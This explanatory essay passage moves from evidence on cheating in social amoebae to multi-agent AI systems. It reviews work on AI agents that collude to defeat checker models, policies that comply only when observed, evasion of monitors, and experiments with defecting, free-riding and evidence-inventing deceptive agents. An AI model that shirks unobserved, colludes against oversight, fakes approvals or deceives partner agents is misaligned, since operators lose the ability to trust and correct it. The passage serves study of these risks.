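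In *Genetic signatures of microbial altruism and cheating* (2018), Noh, Geist and colleagues found that genes whose activity changes when two wild strains develop together had evolved quickly, as in an arms race. *Arms races and cooperation among amoebae in the wild* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2018) quotes a comparison with Lewis Carroll's Alice, who had to keep running to stay in one place.

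De Oliveira, Castillo Morales and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe*, found no support for either reading. They compared the genomes of 67 wild strains and defined four sets of social genes:

- 1,650 "sociality" genes, which have over 90% of their activity in the social stage
- 190 genes that become more active in mixed slugs than in pure ones
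- 1,901 genes more active in either future stalk cells or future spore cells
- 99 genes that turn a strain into a cheater when a mutation breaks them

Only the sociality genes clearly stood out. They varied more among strains and had evolved faster, but this was true at silent sites as well as protein-changing ones. The stalk and spore genes also varied more, but the difference disappeared when the researchers removed the sociality genes from that set. The cheater genes and the mixed-slug genes did not differ from comparable genes in the rest of the genome.

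De Oliveira and colleagues attribute the pattern to disuse. Amoebae feed and divide for many generations between famines, and selection cannot act on a gene while no cell uses it. The researchers call this the Red King process, after the sleeping character in Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*.

The number of damaged genes fits this explanation. The researchers found that 79 sociality genes had a mutation that cuts the protein short in at least one strain, whereas random gene sets of the same size usually had between 46 and 72 such genes. The best evidence is that genes with no link to social life showed the same raised variation. These genes were inactive at every stage the team sampled and presumably work only in other conditions, so conflict between strains in a fruiting body cannot explain their variation.

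### Why the two later studies disagree

Both studies looked at genes that respond to mixing, but they chose them differently. Noh's team compared mixed and pure mounds, using four pairs of strains from Virginia. De Oliveira's team used three strains from North Carolina and sampled slugs after 14 hours. According to de Oliveira and colleagues, 44% of the genes in Noh's 2018 set were used only in the social stage, compared with about 12% in the relevant background. If disuse speeds up evolution, that set should have evolved quickly with or without an arms race.

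They also disagree about silent mutations. Tests for an arms race usually treat silent changes as neutral, meaning that selection ignores them, and use them as a yardstick for the others. One such test gives a number called the direction of selection:

*DoS* = *D*ₙ / (*D*ₙ + *D*ₛ) − *P*ₙ / (*P*ₙ + *P*ₛ)

*D* is the number of fixed differences from a related species and *P* is the number of variants within the species, with *n* marking protein-changing mutations and *s* silent ones. If 30 of a gene's 50 fixed differences change the protein, but only 20 of its 50 variants do, *DoS* is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. A positive value suggests that selection has repeatedly favoured changes to the protein. Weak selection raises both fractions. If they rise from 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.5, for example, *DoS* stays at −0.1.

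De Oliveira and colleagues found the second pattern in the sociality genes. Both fractions were higher than in other genes, but *DoS* was negative and did not differ from its value in other genes. They argue that selection also acts on silent sites in this species, so the usual comparison with those sites can mislead. They also criticise the 2015 study because its results came mostly from blocks of DNA around the cheater genes, and each block usually contains several genes. The researchers also do not seem to have adjusted for the many tests they ran.

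The two groups also drew different conclusions from the same evidence about stalk cells. If a gene is used only in stalk cells, which don't reproduce, selection can keep it working only through the relatives those cells help. Noh, Geist and colleagues found that selection had been removing harmful mutations from stalk genes and took this as evidence of altruism towards relatives. De Oliveira and colleagues found similar variation in stalk and spore genes but drew no such conclusion. They noted that about 90% of these genes are also active in the other type of cell, so selection can act on them in cells that do reproduce.

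De Oliveira's explanation seems the stronger of the two, since it accounts for the earlier patterns and also fits genes unrelated to fruiting. But it does not show that wild strains seldom compete. The researchers compared averages over large sets of genes, and accept that conflict may have shaped a few genes or sites. The highly variable *tgr* recognition genes could be among them. Wild strains may also cheat through genes other than the 99 identified in one laboratory screen. Finally, if all strains have evolved the same best strategy for mixed bodies, selection will remove most new variants, and the genes behind it will look much like other well-maintained genes.

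### Amoebae that stopped fruiting

Larsen, Jahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduced social function in experimentally evolved Dictyostelium discoideum*, looked for signs of conflict in what amoebae lose when they are kept from fruiting. Organisms often lose traits they no longer use, as cave fish have lost working eyes. The researchers reasoned that if competition inside mixed bodies has shaped wild amoebae, strains kept from fruiting should become worse at competing, whereas strains with no adaptations for competition would not.

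The researchers used the same lines as *Testing the coordination hypothesis*, three from each of ten wild strains. These lines had gone through 30 transfers on plentiful bacteria without fruiting. The researchers mixed each line, and each ancestor, in equal numbers with a wild strain that carried a red fluorescent marker.

| Measure | Ancestors | Evolved lines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spores in the mixture | 54.3% | 51.1% |
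| Distance that slugs crawled | 4.01 cm | 3.52 cm |
| Change in cell numbers after 48 hours of growth | – | 26% higher |
| Spores made alone, without food | 931,000 | 906,000 |

Slug travel and growth served as controls. Slug travel, which is useful in nature but had no use on the plates, declined, while growth, which remained useful, improved. The small difference in spore production when the lines developed alone was not statistically significant, so the evolved lines had not simply become bad at forming spores. Larsen and colleagues conclude that *D. discoideum* probably cheats in nature. They add that the lines may have lost resistance to cheating instead of the ability to cheat, which would still imply conflict.

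The decline looks real but small. The main statistical test treated each spore as a separate observation, which overstates the evidence because there were only ten strains and 30 lines. A second analysis accounted for this and was also significant, though the paper does not report its figures.

It is less certain that this decline points to a history of cheating. The slug result shows that the evolved lines had lost some of their general ability to develop. A strain's share of the spores may depend on the same abilities, such as developing on time or responding correctly to signals, which every strain also needs in bodies made of a single strain. Selection would then maintain these abilities in nature even if different strains never met. The test of spore numbers rules out only one form of this explanation, since a strain can make plenty of spores alone and still do badly next to cells that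 develop faster.

Faster growth could also have changed the result directly. In their 2020 study of mixed mounds, Noh and colleagues list a cell's stage in its division cycle among the known influences on whether it becomes spore or stalk. Larsen's team harvested all lines after 34 to 36 hours of growth, when the faster-growing lines may have been at a different stage from the slower ones.

A stronger test would let some lines fruit in every round, but only in clonal bodies. This would keep selection for normal development and remove only contact with strangers. If these lines also lost part of their share in mixtures, competition with strangers had most likely maintained that share.

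The wild data allow for some such competition. A strain that makes up half of the cells but forms 54% of the spores gets about 8% more than its fair share. If between 8% and 23% of its cells fruit in mixed bodies, it gains roughly 0.6% to 2% per round of fruiting. This estimate is rough because wild mixtures are seldom equal. Such a gain could matter over many famines if the strain does not lose more while feeding.

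### Why bodies that form by aggregation have stayed simple

According to Jahan and colleagues, aggregation evolved at least seven times among eukaryotes, but none of those lineages has produced anything like an animal. A *D. discoideum* body has up to four types of supporting cell, while some animals have hundreds of cell types. The most common explanation is that conflict among aggregating cells kept them from depending fully on each other.

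*Group Formation Relatedness and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) compared species and found that only lineages with clonal groups had become permanently multicellular. If the two traits were unrelated, the probability that all nine permanent lineages would be clonal is less than 1 in 100. Species with clonal groups also tended to have more types of cell and were more likely to have sterile cells. But clonal groups differ from aggregated ones in more than relatedness, because their cells also stay attached from the start and many of those cells never live alone.

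Pentz and colleagues separated some of these effects in *Ecological Advantages and Evolutionary Limitations of Aggregative Multicellular Development* (2020). They made one kind of baker's yeast in which separate cells produced a sticky protein and clumped together, and another in which daughter cells stayed attached to their mothers. They then alternated periods of growth with selection for sinking quickly, which favours large groups.

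The clumping yeast did better when each kind grew alone, but lost to the attached yeast when the two grew together. Groups of the attached yeast got caught in the clumps and sank with them without making any sticky protein. A mathematical model suggested that recognition would not easily solve this. Clumping cells that accepted only their own kind avoided exploitation, but while they were rare they could not find enough partners to form groups quickly. Cells aggregate quickly by joining any cell nearby, which also lets unrelated cells into the group.

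A review by some of the same researchers, *Why have aggregative multicellular organisms stayed simple?* (Márquez-Zacarías and colleagues, 2021), adds an explanation that does not involve cheating. All known aggregating organisms spend part of their lives, usually most, as separate cells. A mutation that improves the body but slows the growth of single cells is therefore selected against for much of the time. Suppose a mutation increases the number of successful spores by 10% but reduces growth by 1% in each cell generation. With ten generations between famines, the losses add up to about 10% and cancel the gain. With five, the mutation would spread. An animal's cells are always part of a body, so they have no separate stage in which such a mutation would be selected against.

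The genome study by de Oliveira and colleagues supports a related explanation. If selection acts only weakly on genes for the social stage, harmful mutations last longer in them, and small improvements to the body are more likely to disappear by chance. This would happen even if all the cells in each body were genetically identical. Neither explanation rules out conflict, and the three could reinforce one another. It would be useful to compare aggregating species whose bodies have equally related cells but which spend different lengths of time as single cells, though aggregation has so few independent origins that the evidence would be weak.

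Schaal, La Fortezza and Velicer (2025), in *Predation, evo-devo, and historical contingency*, kept *M. xanthus* with a bacteria-eating nematode. The number and shape of the bacterium's fruiting bodies evolved in response to the nematode, whether or not the bacterium also had *Escherichia coli* to eat. Lineages descended from an ancestor with an antibiotic-resistance mutation evolved less. Predators and genetic history, as well as any conflict among cells, can therefore affect the form of a species' aggregated bodies.

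Aggregation may also have played a part in the origin of animals, although biologists have often ruled this out because they expected preventing cheating to be too great a burden. In *A unicellular relative links aggregative multicellularity to animal origins*, Li, Dharamshi and colleagues (2026) studied *Ministeria vibrans*, a single-celled marine organism closely related to animals. Earlier observers had seen only clumps of about five cells. When Li's team grew it with just one kind of bacterium, it formed clusters of hundreds of cells, and clusters remained in the cultures for at least 60 days.

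The clusters grew by cells coming together rather than by division. Groups of dozens of cells appeared within 24 hours, which is enough time for only one or two divisions, and clusters still formed when the researchers blocked DNA copying with a drug. As the clusters grew, the cells increased the activity of many genes whose counterparts help animal cells stick together and signal to one another. Among the cell adhesion genes whose activity followed a clear pattern over time, 92% became more active. Li and colleagues suggest that clustering improves feeding and may help the cells mate.

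They argue that the single-celled ancestors of animals may have used these genes to aggregate before animals used them to build bodies. Three other close relatives of animals also aggregate, which fits this idea, but *M. vibrans* has been evolving separately from animals for as long as animals have existed, so its behaviour need not be ancestral. Even if those ancestors did aggregate, animals could have begun developing from a single cell later and kept the adhesion genes. The experiments do not show whether unrelated strains of *M. vibrans* would join the same cluster, or whether one strain could exploit another within it.

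## Whether AI systems built from different models are a fair comparison

The microbial findings suggest that a mixed AI system, which gathers separate models or agents much as an aggregated body gathers cells, might also contain parts that take more than they contribute. The argument needs four premises:

- The parts have different origins.
- They share the result but may bear different costs.
- A part that contributes less can gain by doing so.
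- People or programs then keep or copy that part more than the others.

Direct comparisons between AI systems and social amoebae are hard to find. The nearest is a passing remark in Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, which lists slime moulds among the marginal cases of evolution by natural selection because they lack a clear divide between reproductive and other cells or between generations. The remark is about evolution in general, not cheating. Extending the findings on cheating amoebae to AI systems built from different models is therefore an inference, and it works better for some systems than for others.

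Three cases show how these systems differ. In a pipeline, one firm passes work between several models. In a joint task, agents with different owners work together, as when a buyer's agent and a seller's agent arrange a delivery. In pooled training, several organisations contribute data or computing power to one model that they all use.

### Where the premises hold

Parts with different jobs can share an origin. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares one base model that fills several roles, such as coder, reviewer and planner, to one genome that produces many cell types. The roles differ only in the context each copy receives. A pipeline built this way resembles a clonal body, while a pipeline that combines models from several developers resembles a chimera. Agents with different owners may also be closely related, since Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent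 Risks from Advanced AI*, expect a small number of similar models to power many agents.

Relatedness in Hamilton's rule, however, means similarity at the cheating gene. The AI equivalent is probably whatever determines whether a part works for the group or for itself, and that may lie in its instructions rather than its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. By this argument, two agents with identical weights are unrelated if they take orders from rival firms.

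Costs are hardest to identify in a pipeline. The firm pays for all the computing, so a model saves nothing for itself by skipping work. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that even retraining or replacement is not a cost to a trained policy (the learned rule that turns situations into actions). Training can still create something like a cost if a developer rewards a model for finishing quickly, because every check the model skips then improves its score.

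In a joint task, each owner pays for its own agent and wants its own result. This is why Hammond and colleagues warn that aligning every agent with its owner does not prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge.

Pooled training is the easiest case for working out whether a part gains by contributing less. Suppose ten firms pool data, and each firm that contributes loses 1 unit of value but adds 5 units, which all ten share equally. A firm gets back only 0.5 from its own contribution, so it does better by withholding its data and using the model anyway. With four firms, each gets back 1.25, so it does better by contributing. The arithmetic is the same as in Hamilton's rule, with 1/*n* in place of *r*, where *n* is the number of firms. Here again the cheater is an organisation, not a model.

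A model in a pipeline can gain by skipping work if the firm judges only the joint result. Suppose one model writes code and another approves all of it without running any tests. If the errors surface months later, the second model looks fast and cheap, and the firm may keep it over a slower one that runs the tests. Hammond and colleagues list credit assignment, the problem of working out which part deserves credit for a result, among the reasons agents fail to cooperate even when they share a goal.

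Agents with different owners have additional ways to gain. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a fictional scenario in which corporations replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the weaker constraint has more options, so it usually does better.

### Heredity and selection

Cheaters become a lasting problem only if their traits persist and spread, and the comparison is most open to dispute on this point. Hendrycks argues that AI development will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Later AI systems can resemble earlier ones without reproduction when developers reuse a successful design, dataset or training environment.

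Hammond and colleagues separate two processes that this account treats as one. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a model's weights to improve its score, resembles the development of one organism. The choices of developers, customers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban resemble evolution. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) adds a comparison between learned improvements that pass to later models and Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what a parent acquired during its life.

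Shared training data could weaken the comparison with microbes. A cheating amoeba spreads its mutation by leaving more spores, but a shortcut that one model learns could reach others through that data, without anyone copying the model that found it. Relatedness within the original group would then be a poor predictor of how far the shortcut spreads.

Some authors doubt that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, or meet them strongly enough. According to *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026), AI systems routinely undergo forms of selection but do not naturally have heritable variation, because many models are single units that cannot generate variants of themselves. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's minimal conditions but think it a weak case of natural selection, because engineers foresee the effects of their changes and can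 replace a whole design at once. Developers also borrow improvements from one another, which mixes the lines of descent.

Boudry and Friederich prefer a comparison with domestication, arguing that firms in a ruthless market can select for obedient AI just as breeders can select for docility. But they agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) describes Darwinian selection as proven to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in living things. Rainey, in a viewpoint for Max Planck Research (2023), similarly distinguishes AIs that people train for specific purposes from AIs that can themselves take part in natural selection, and considers it risky to build the second kind.

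Domestication is the better description of a firm's pipeline today, but it protects the firm only from traits the firm can see. A breeder can select against biting because bites are easy to notice. Baum and colleagues point out that training can score only recorded behaviour, so a policy that always follows a rule and one that follows it only when it might be observed can receive the same score. Developers then deploy the model, find some failures, and train against those. Each round removes the misbehaviour they caught and leaves the rest. Deliberate selection can therefore preserve a model that shirks when unobserved as easily as blind selection can.

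The comparison assumes copying, which happens more fully in a joint task than in pooled training, because owners will tend to copy whichever agents win for them. In pooled training, a model does not inherit free-riding, but a firm that profited by withholding data can do so again, and other firms can imitate it. If nobody keeps or copies the part that shirks, it may still spoil one result, but shirkers will not accumulate as they did in the laboratory populations of amoebae.

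### Narrow aims without selfishness

A part can also damage the whole without gaining anything. The biologist Michael Levin (not the Levin of the amoeba resistance study) describes cancer this way. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (Moreddu and Levin, 2025) describes a cancer cell as disconnecting from the electrical and chemical network that holds the plan of the organ. The scale of the goals the cell can pursue, which Moreddu and Levin call its cognitive light cone, shrinks to that of its single-celled ancestors, and the rest of the body becomes just its environment.

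Baum and colleagues apply this to groups of AI agents. In their reading of Levin, cancer cells are narrower in scope than other cells because their links to the rest have weakened, but they are not more selfish. Similarly, mutual observation weakens as a group of agents grows. An agent that can watch nine others sees everyone else in a group of ten, but fewer than 1% of the others in a group of 1,000.

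This comparison fits a pipeline of AI models better than cheating does, because it doesn't require that any part benefits or that the behaviour is inherited. For example, a model trained only to write short summaries might leave out a warning that the next model needs, even if its training never rewarded it at the next model's expense.

Moreddu and Levin thought that computers could not yet fail this way because their parts are passive and have no significant agendas of their own. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) also dismisses "robot cancer" for now, but warns that this could change if the parts gain autonomy. This reasoning applies better to ordinary computers than to groups of AI agents, which already choose tools and pursue goals over many steps.

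### Whom relatedness aligns

Relatedness aligns cells only with each other. A fruiting body has no outside operator whose wishes could matter, and a clone succeeds when its genes reach the next generation. An AI system does have an operator, and its parts could cooperate perfectly on something the operator does not want.

Hendrycks makes this point about AI and humanity as a whole, writing that kin selection among AIs would make them "nepotistic toward one another, not toward us". Hammond and colleagues describe how AIs could come to favor one another without evolution. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent facing a close copy of itself might reason that the copy will choose as it does, and so cooperate. This cooperation is useful when the two share a task, but many methods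 for keeping AI safe rely on one system checking or challenging another, and copies could defeat the check by cooperating. Hammond and colleagues call this collusion.

High relatedness could therefore reduce cheating between the parts while making it easier for them to act together against the operator. Replacing each part's narrow goal with a wider one has a similar weakness. Baum and colleagues cite a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which some agents risked their own tasks for the group while the group worked against what the humans wanted. Wider goals are also no easier to verify, because they too have to come from training on observed behaviour.

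### Counterparts of the biological checks

Each check on cheating in microbes has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Check in microbes | Closest AI counterpart | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Single-cell bottleneck | Building every part from one vetted model | Every copy has any flaw that the vetting missed, and instructions or further training can make copies diverge |
| Kin recognition | Authentication, which proves who runs an agent or which model it uses | Proof of origin does not show how an agent will behave |
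| Policing | Monitoring by people or by other models | Agents can learn what the monitor misses, and removal may cost them nothing |
| Pleiotropy | Skills that a model loses if it stops cooperating | Such skills are hypothetical, and further training might separate them from cooperation |

Two of these matches have some precedent. *Biological Motifs* contains part of the first, and for the second, Hendrycks lists coalitions of cooperators that restrain defectors among the more promising remedies. The matches for recognition and pleiotropy are inferences from the biology.

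A bottleneck removes non-fruiting mutants without anyone inspecting the founding cell, because a body founded by such a mutant fails. Vetting a model relies instead on a test, which may miss something. A closer imitation of the bottleneck would be to build a trial system entirely from copies of the candidate model, so that a model that leaves the work to other models would have none to rely on. Like a clonal body, this would expose an obligate cheater but not a facultative one. AI systems do have one advantage over bodies, which is that an operator could restart from the vetted model for every task. *Biological Motifs* notes that creating an agent, unlike cell division, takes few resources and is reversible.

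Authentication has the same weakness as the *tgr* markers, which cannot exclude a cheater that arises within the strain. A credential would keep out an unknown agent but admit a trusted one even if its owner had changed its instructions. Hammond and colleagues list secure protocols for interaction between agents as a research direction, not a finished safeguard.

Monitoring differs from policing in what the parties stand to lose. In *M. xanthus*, cells that had evolved to police cheaters benefited from suppressing them, and the cheaters left fewer spores. Baum and colleagues discuss the philosopher David Gauthier's argument that always complying can be more rational than complying only when watched. The argument requires that others can judge an agent's disposition better than chance, and that defectors are worse off because they lose future cooperation. In their view, a trained policy meets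 neither condition. Exclusion might still work in a joint task, because an owner loses business if nobody will deal with their agent.

Monitoring also selects for evasion. The viewpoint in Max Planck Research describes experiments by Ofria and colleagues on digital organisms, programs far simpler than current AI. Some mutants could sense when they were outside their main environment. Ofria then randomly varied the test environment to prevent this, but mutants evolved that hedged their bets.

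Pleiotropy is the weakest of the four matches. A *dimA* mutant cannot ignore the stalk signal without harming its own spores, but a model might keep all its skills and change only how it uses them. Hammond and colleagues treat an agent's capabilities and dispositions as partly separate. Some skills may help with both cooperation and cheating, since predicting what a partner needs is also useful for exploiting it.

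### Copies or a mixture

The amoeba results seem to favour building AI systems from copies of one checked model. Copies with the same instructions have no rival interests for a cheater to exploit, and the developer has only one model to check. Models trained separately may also work badly together without any cheating, as amoeba lines that evolved separately sometimes do. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of failure between AI systems miscoordination.

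Hammond's team nevertheless suggests diversifying agents and their underlying models, because copies share faults, biases and security holes. Hendrycks also notes that variation limits cascading errors, just as planting several seed varieties stops one disease from destroying a whole field. But Hendrycks lists variation as a condition for natural selection too, so the diversity that protects a group from shared faults also helps make selection possible.

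Whether using different models makes a system more or less likely to fail depends on how the models are connected. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw, copies of a model always share its flaw, and different models have flaws independently. A chain of ten models that fails if any one is flawed has a 1% chance of failing if the models are copies, but nearly 10% if they are all different. A pair of checkers that fails only if both are flawed also has a 1% chance of failing if they are copies, but only 0.01% if they are different.

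Using a different model as the checker helps less than the calculation suggests, because models from different developers learn from overlapping data and so share some flaws. Still, the calculation supports using copies of one model for work that passes from part to part and a different model to check it, especially since copies may be more likely to collude.

In either arrangement, Baum and colleagues would put fixed limits where agents connect, such as at interfaces and shared resources, so that no agent could take a forbidden action, whatever its inclinations. These limits would cover only rules precise enough to check formally, so they would not address problems such as an agent misleading its partner. No check in the microbes works this way, because nobody outside a fruiting body imposes limits on its cells.

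## Tests and incidents involving groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun testing groups of agents built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, to see whether uncooperative agents gain from the group and whether they spread. Most of these tests use simple games with points, so that researchers can see exactly who contributes and who gains.

The experiments differ in where the uncooperative agent comes from. Researchers who plant one, with a script or an instruction, can measure the damage it does but not how often such an agent would appear. They can test whether defection arises by itself by giving every agent the same neutral instructions, and whether defection would last by letting successful strategies spread.

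### A scripted defector among four models

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four different language models play a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them take part, but anyone can catch a hare alone. In each of five rounds, every player broadcasts one word and then chooses stag or hare. If all four choose stag, each earns 10 points. Otherwise, those who chose stag earn nothing and those who chose hare earn 3. Each model was prompted to maximise its own score.

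The first line-up was Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Over 20 games without a defector, all four chose stag in 77% of rounds. The researchers then replaced one randomly chosen player with a script that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. The group's success rate fell to 0%, as the rules guarantee when any player hunts hare. The other three players chose stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second, after the script's first false broadcast. Their average over all five rounds was 50%.

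Whenever they played as honest players, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for the rest of the game after the first broken promise. Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. The models that switched earned 2.42 points a round, compared with 0.45 for those that kept trying to hunt stag. GPT-4o, which joined two later line-ups, sometimes hunted hare in the first round, before anyone had broken a promise.

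The script was not a cheater in the sense that Schaal and colleagues use for microbes, because a hare is worth 3 points whatever the other players do, so the script gained nothing from their cooperation. Its behavior was closer to sabotage, since it earned twice as much as its partners but far less than the 8 points a round that players averaged without it. Defectors also do much more damage in this game than in a fruiting body, since *M. xanthus* still built normal mounds when half of the cells were *csgA* mutants.

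In another version, the saboteur script hunted hare only half of the time, which helps separate the effect of the other models' reactions from the effect of the game's rules. If the other models had cooperated as often as before, the group would have succeeded in about 38% of rounds, but it succeeded in only 12%. The difference came from how they responded to broken promises. El Mir and colleagues report that the script earned 11% more than its partners, but the uncertainty in both averages is several times larger than that difference.

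Groups also failed with no defector. When each player could see the messages of only two neighbours and was told so, all four chose stag in just 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the players, all four chose stag in every round. The researchers conclude that players cooperate less because they know messages are hidden, not because they lack the messages. But the prompt that disclosed the restriction also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question could have caused some of the drop.

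### A greedy agent and a shared resource

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation called GovSim, in which four agents negotiate and then take from a shared stock, such as fish in a lake. The stock regrows between rounds but collapses if the agents take too much. The researchers instructed one agent to behave uncooperatively in one of six ways, including taking more than its share, lying, making threats and hoarding out of fear. Before each simulation, other software wrote several plans for this agent and chose the best, partly by how much the agent would gain and how hard the plan would be to detect. The software then revised the plan as the conversation went on.

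The simulation ran for up to 12 rounds, with these average survival times:

| Model behind the agents | All cooperative | One uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 rounds | 6.0 rounds |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 rounds | 5.2 rounds |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10 rounds | 3.5 rounds |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8 rounds | 2.0 rounds |
| Mistral-Large | 6.7 rounds | 4.6 rounds |
| Mistral-7B | 1 round | 1 round |

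The paper's summary contrasts these collapses with cooperative groups that always last 12 rounds, but that was true only for the two GPT models. Mistral-7B agents used up the stock in the first round even without a planted defector. With GPT-4.1-mini in the fishing version, greed and grabbing resources early did the most damage. The stock lasted longer with lying, and punishing other agents did the least harm because the punishment began only when someone else overused the resource.

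The planted uncooperative agent probably collected less than it would have by cooperating. With GPT-4.1-mini, agents collected 120 units each in cooperative groups, but an average of 48 in groups with one uncooperative agent. Inequality rose from 0 to 0.3 on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares. If the three other agents collected equal amounts, the uncooperative one had about 55% of the total, or roughly 105 units. The estimate is rough because the published figures average over all the uncooperative behaviours. It suggests the same pattern as the illustrative model of amoebae, in which a cheater gets a larger share of a smaller total. Such an agent would look successful if it were compared only with its own partners.

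### Free-riding that nobody planted

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), no agent had instructions to defect, and the prompts did not suggest a goal. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so with all seven in one group,

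payoff = 20 − own contribution + 1.6 × (all contributions) / 7

Each token an agent contributes returns about 0.23 tokens to that agent. If all seven agents contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If one keeps everything while the other six contribute everything, it ends with about 47 and they end with about 27. If nobody contributes, each ends with 20. The free-rider gains directly from the others' contributions, so it resembles a cheating microbe much more closely than the scripted hare hunter does. In each round, agents could also choose to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

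The researchers counted an agent as a free-rider in any round when it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. Agents running on four models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B) were never free-riders, and their average contributions ranged from 13.7 to 18.7 tokens. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, o1-mini agents were free-riders 69% of the time and o1-preview agents 51%. One o1-mini agent argued in a written explanation that contributing nothing was best where no one could impose sanctions.

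Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability can make models less cooperative, but their results for a third reasoning model, o3-mini, support this less clearly. When they raised its reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, while its free-riding rate went from 7% to 0% to 30%. The high-effort and o1-preview results each come from a single run. The experiment shows that free-riding can arise without anyone deliberately introducing it, but the reasoning models all came from one company and are now old, so it doesn't establish that current ones tend to free-ride.

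The free-riding groups also earned less. Like a body made only of cheater cells, a group of free-riders has no cooperators to exploit. Agents on o1-mini averaged 39.8 tokens a round, including the extra tokens for rewards and punishments, compared with 46.8 for Llama-3.3-70B and 48.1 for GPT-4o.

The experiment gives little evidence about policing. People who played a similar game in an earlier study punished more than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse. But the cooperative models played only with copies of themselves and met no free-riders, so they had little reason to punish. A test of policing would need a free-rider in the group.

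### Selection for selfish instructions

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated what happens when people copy the agents that earn more. They asked each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and turn them into short programs. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group (Collective), and half for one that served the agent itself (Selfish).

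One game was a public goods game, in which a contribution costs 1 point and adds 2 points for the group to share. In another, everyone benefited if at least half of the group contributed to preventing a disaster. The third involved a shared resource that regrows.

The simulation had 512 users, each with an assistant that combined one model with one instruction. The assistants played in randomly formed groups of 4 or 64, for 20 rounds a game. Each user then looked at the results of another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy the other user's model and instruction if that user had earned more. The researchers ran this for 2,000 generations with occasional random changes and repeated it 100 times. They scored welfare from 0%, the worst possible total for the group, to 100%, the best.

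| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

This simulation is the nearest AI counterpart to the amoeba lines that Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues mixed thoroughly after every round. In both, cooperators keep meeting random partners, and the strategies that do best within groups spread even as the groups do worse. But the simulated users copy a choice of model and an instruction, so a population can become selfish without any change to a model's weights. In the public goods game with groups of 64, 65% of users ended up using GPT-5.4 Mini with a Selfish instruction.

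Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation lasts better in small groups because some of them happen to contain only Collective agents, and those groups do very well. This probably does not fully explain the results of the public goods game. In a group of four, a player who contributes 1 point gets back only half a point from it, so with random groups, agents that always contributed would lose ground to agents that never did. Many of the Collective strategies cooperated only if enough other players had done so in the previous round. Over 20 rounds, such a strategy can benefit from cooperation while limiting its losses to free-riders.

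The instruction also did not fully determine how the strategies behaved. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective strategies cooperated 39% of the time across all the possible histories that the researchers checked, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's.

No real users took part. The simulation assumes that people copy whoever earns more, and the researchers note that it leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. The agents were anonymous and could not communicate. The results changed with the strength of selection, though larger groups remained at greater risk of poor outcomes.

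Imitation may have a different effect when agents can enforce rules. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that harvest a shared resource, learn from more successful peers, vote on a group norm and can give up some of their own gains to punish others. They report that punishment and learning from peers can produce cooperation with several language models. In a version with simple rule-following agents, cooperation faded after the researchers switched off punishment. This fits the evidence on policing in *M. xanthus*, but the two simulations differ in too many ways to show that punishment alone explains their different results.

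### A deceptive model inside a combined system

In the games, each agent makes its own moves and keeps its own score. The parts of a "mixture of agents" are joined more closely, because they produce one answer together. Three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write improved versions, and a seventh combines the improved versions into a final reply. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested what happens when some of these parts are deceptive. (This Wolf is not the one who studied spore quality.)

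Most of the mixtures combined models from different developers. On a benchmark of 805 general questions, one mixture's answers beat those of a reference model 49.2% of the time, after a correction for length, compared with 38.1% for the final model alone. The researchers then told one model in the second layer to argue against the answers it received and allowed it to invent evidence. The mixture's win rate fell to 37.9%, so one deceptive model among seven removed the whole benefit of combining them.

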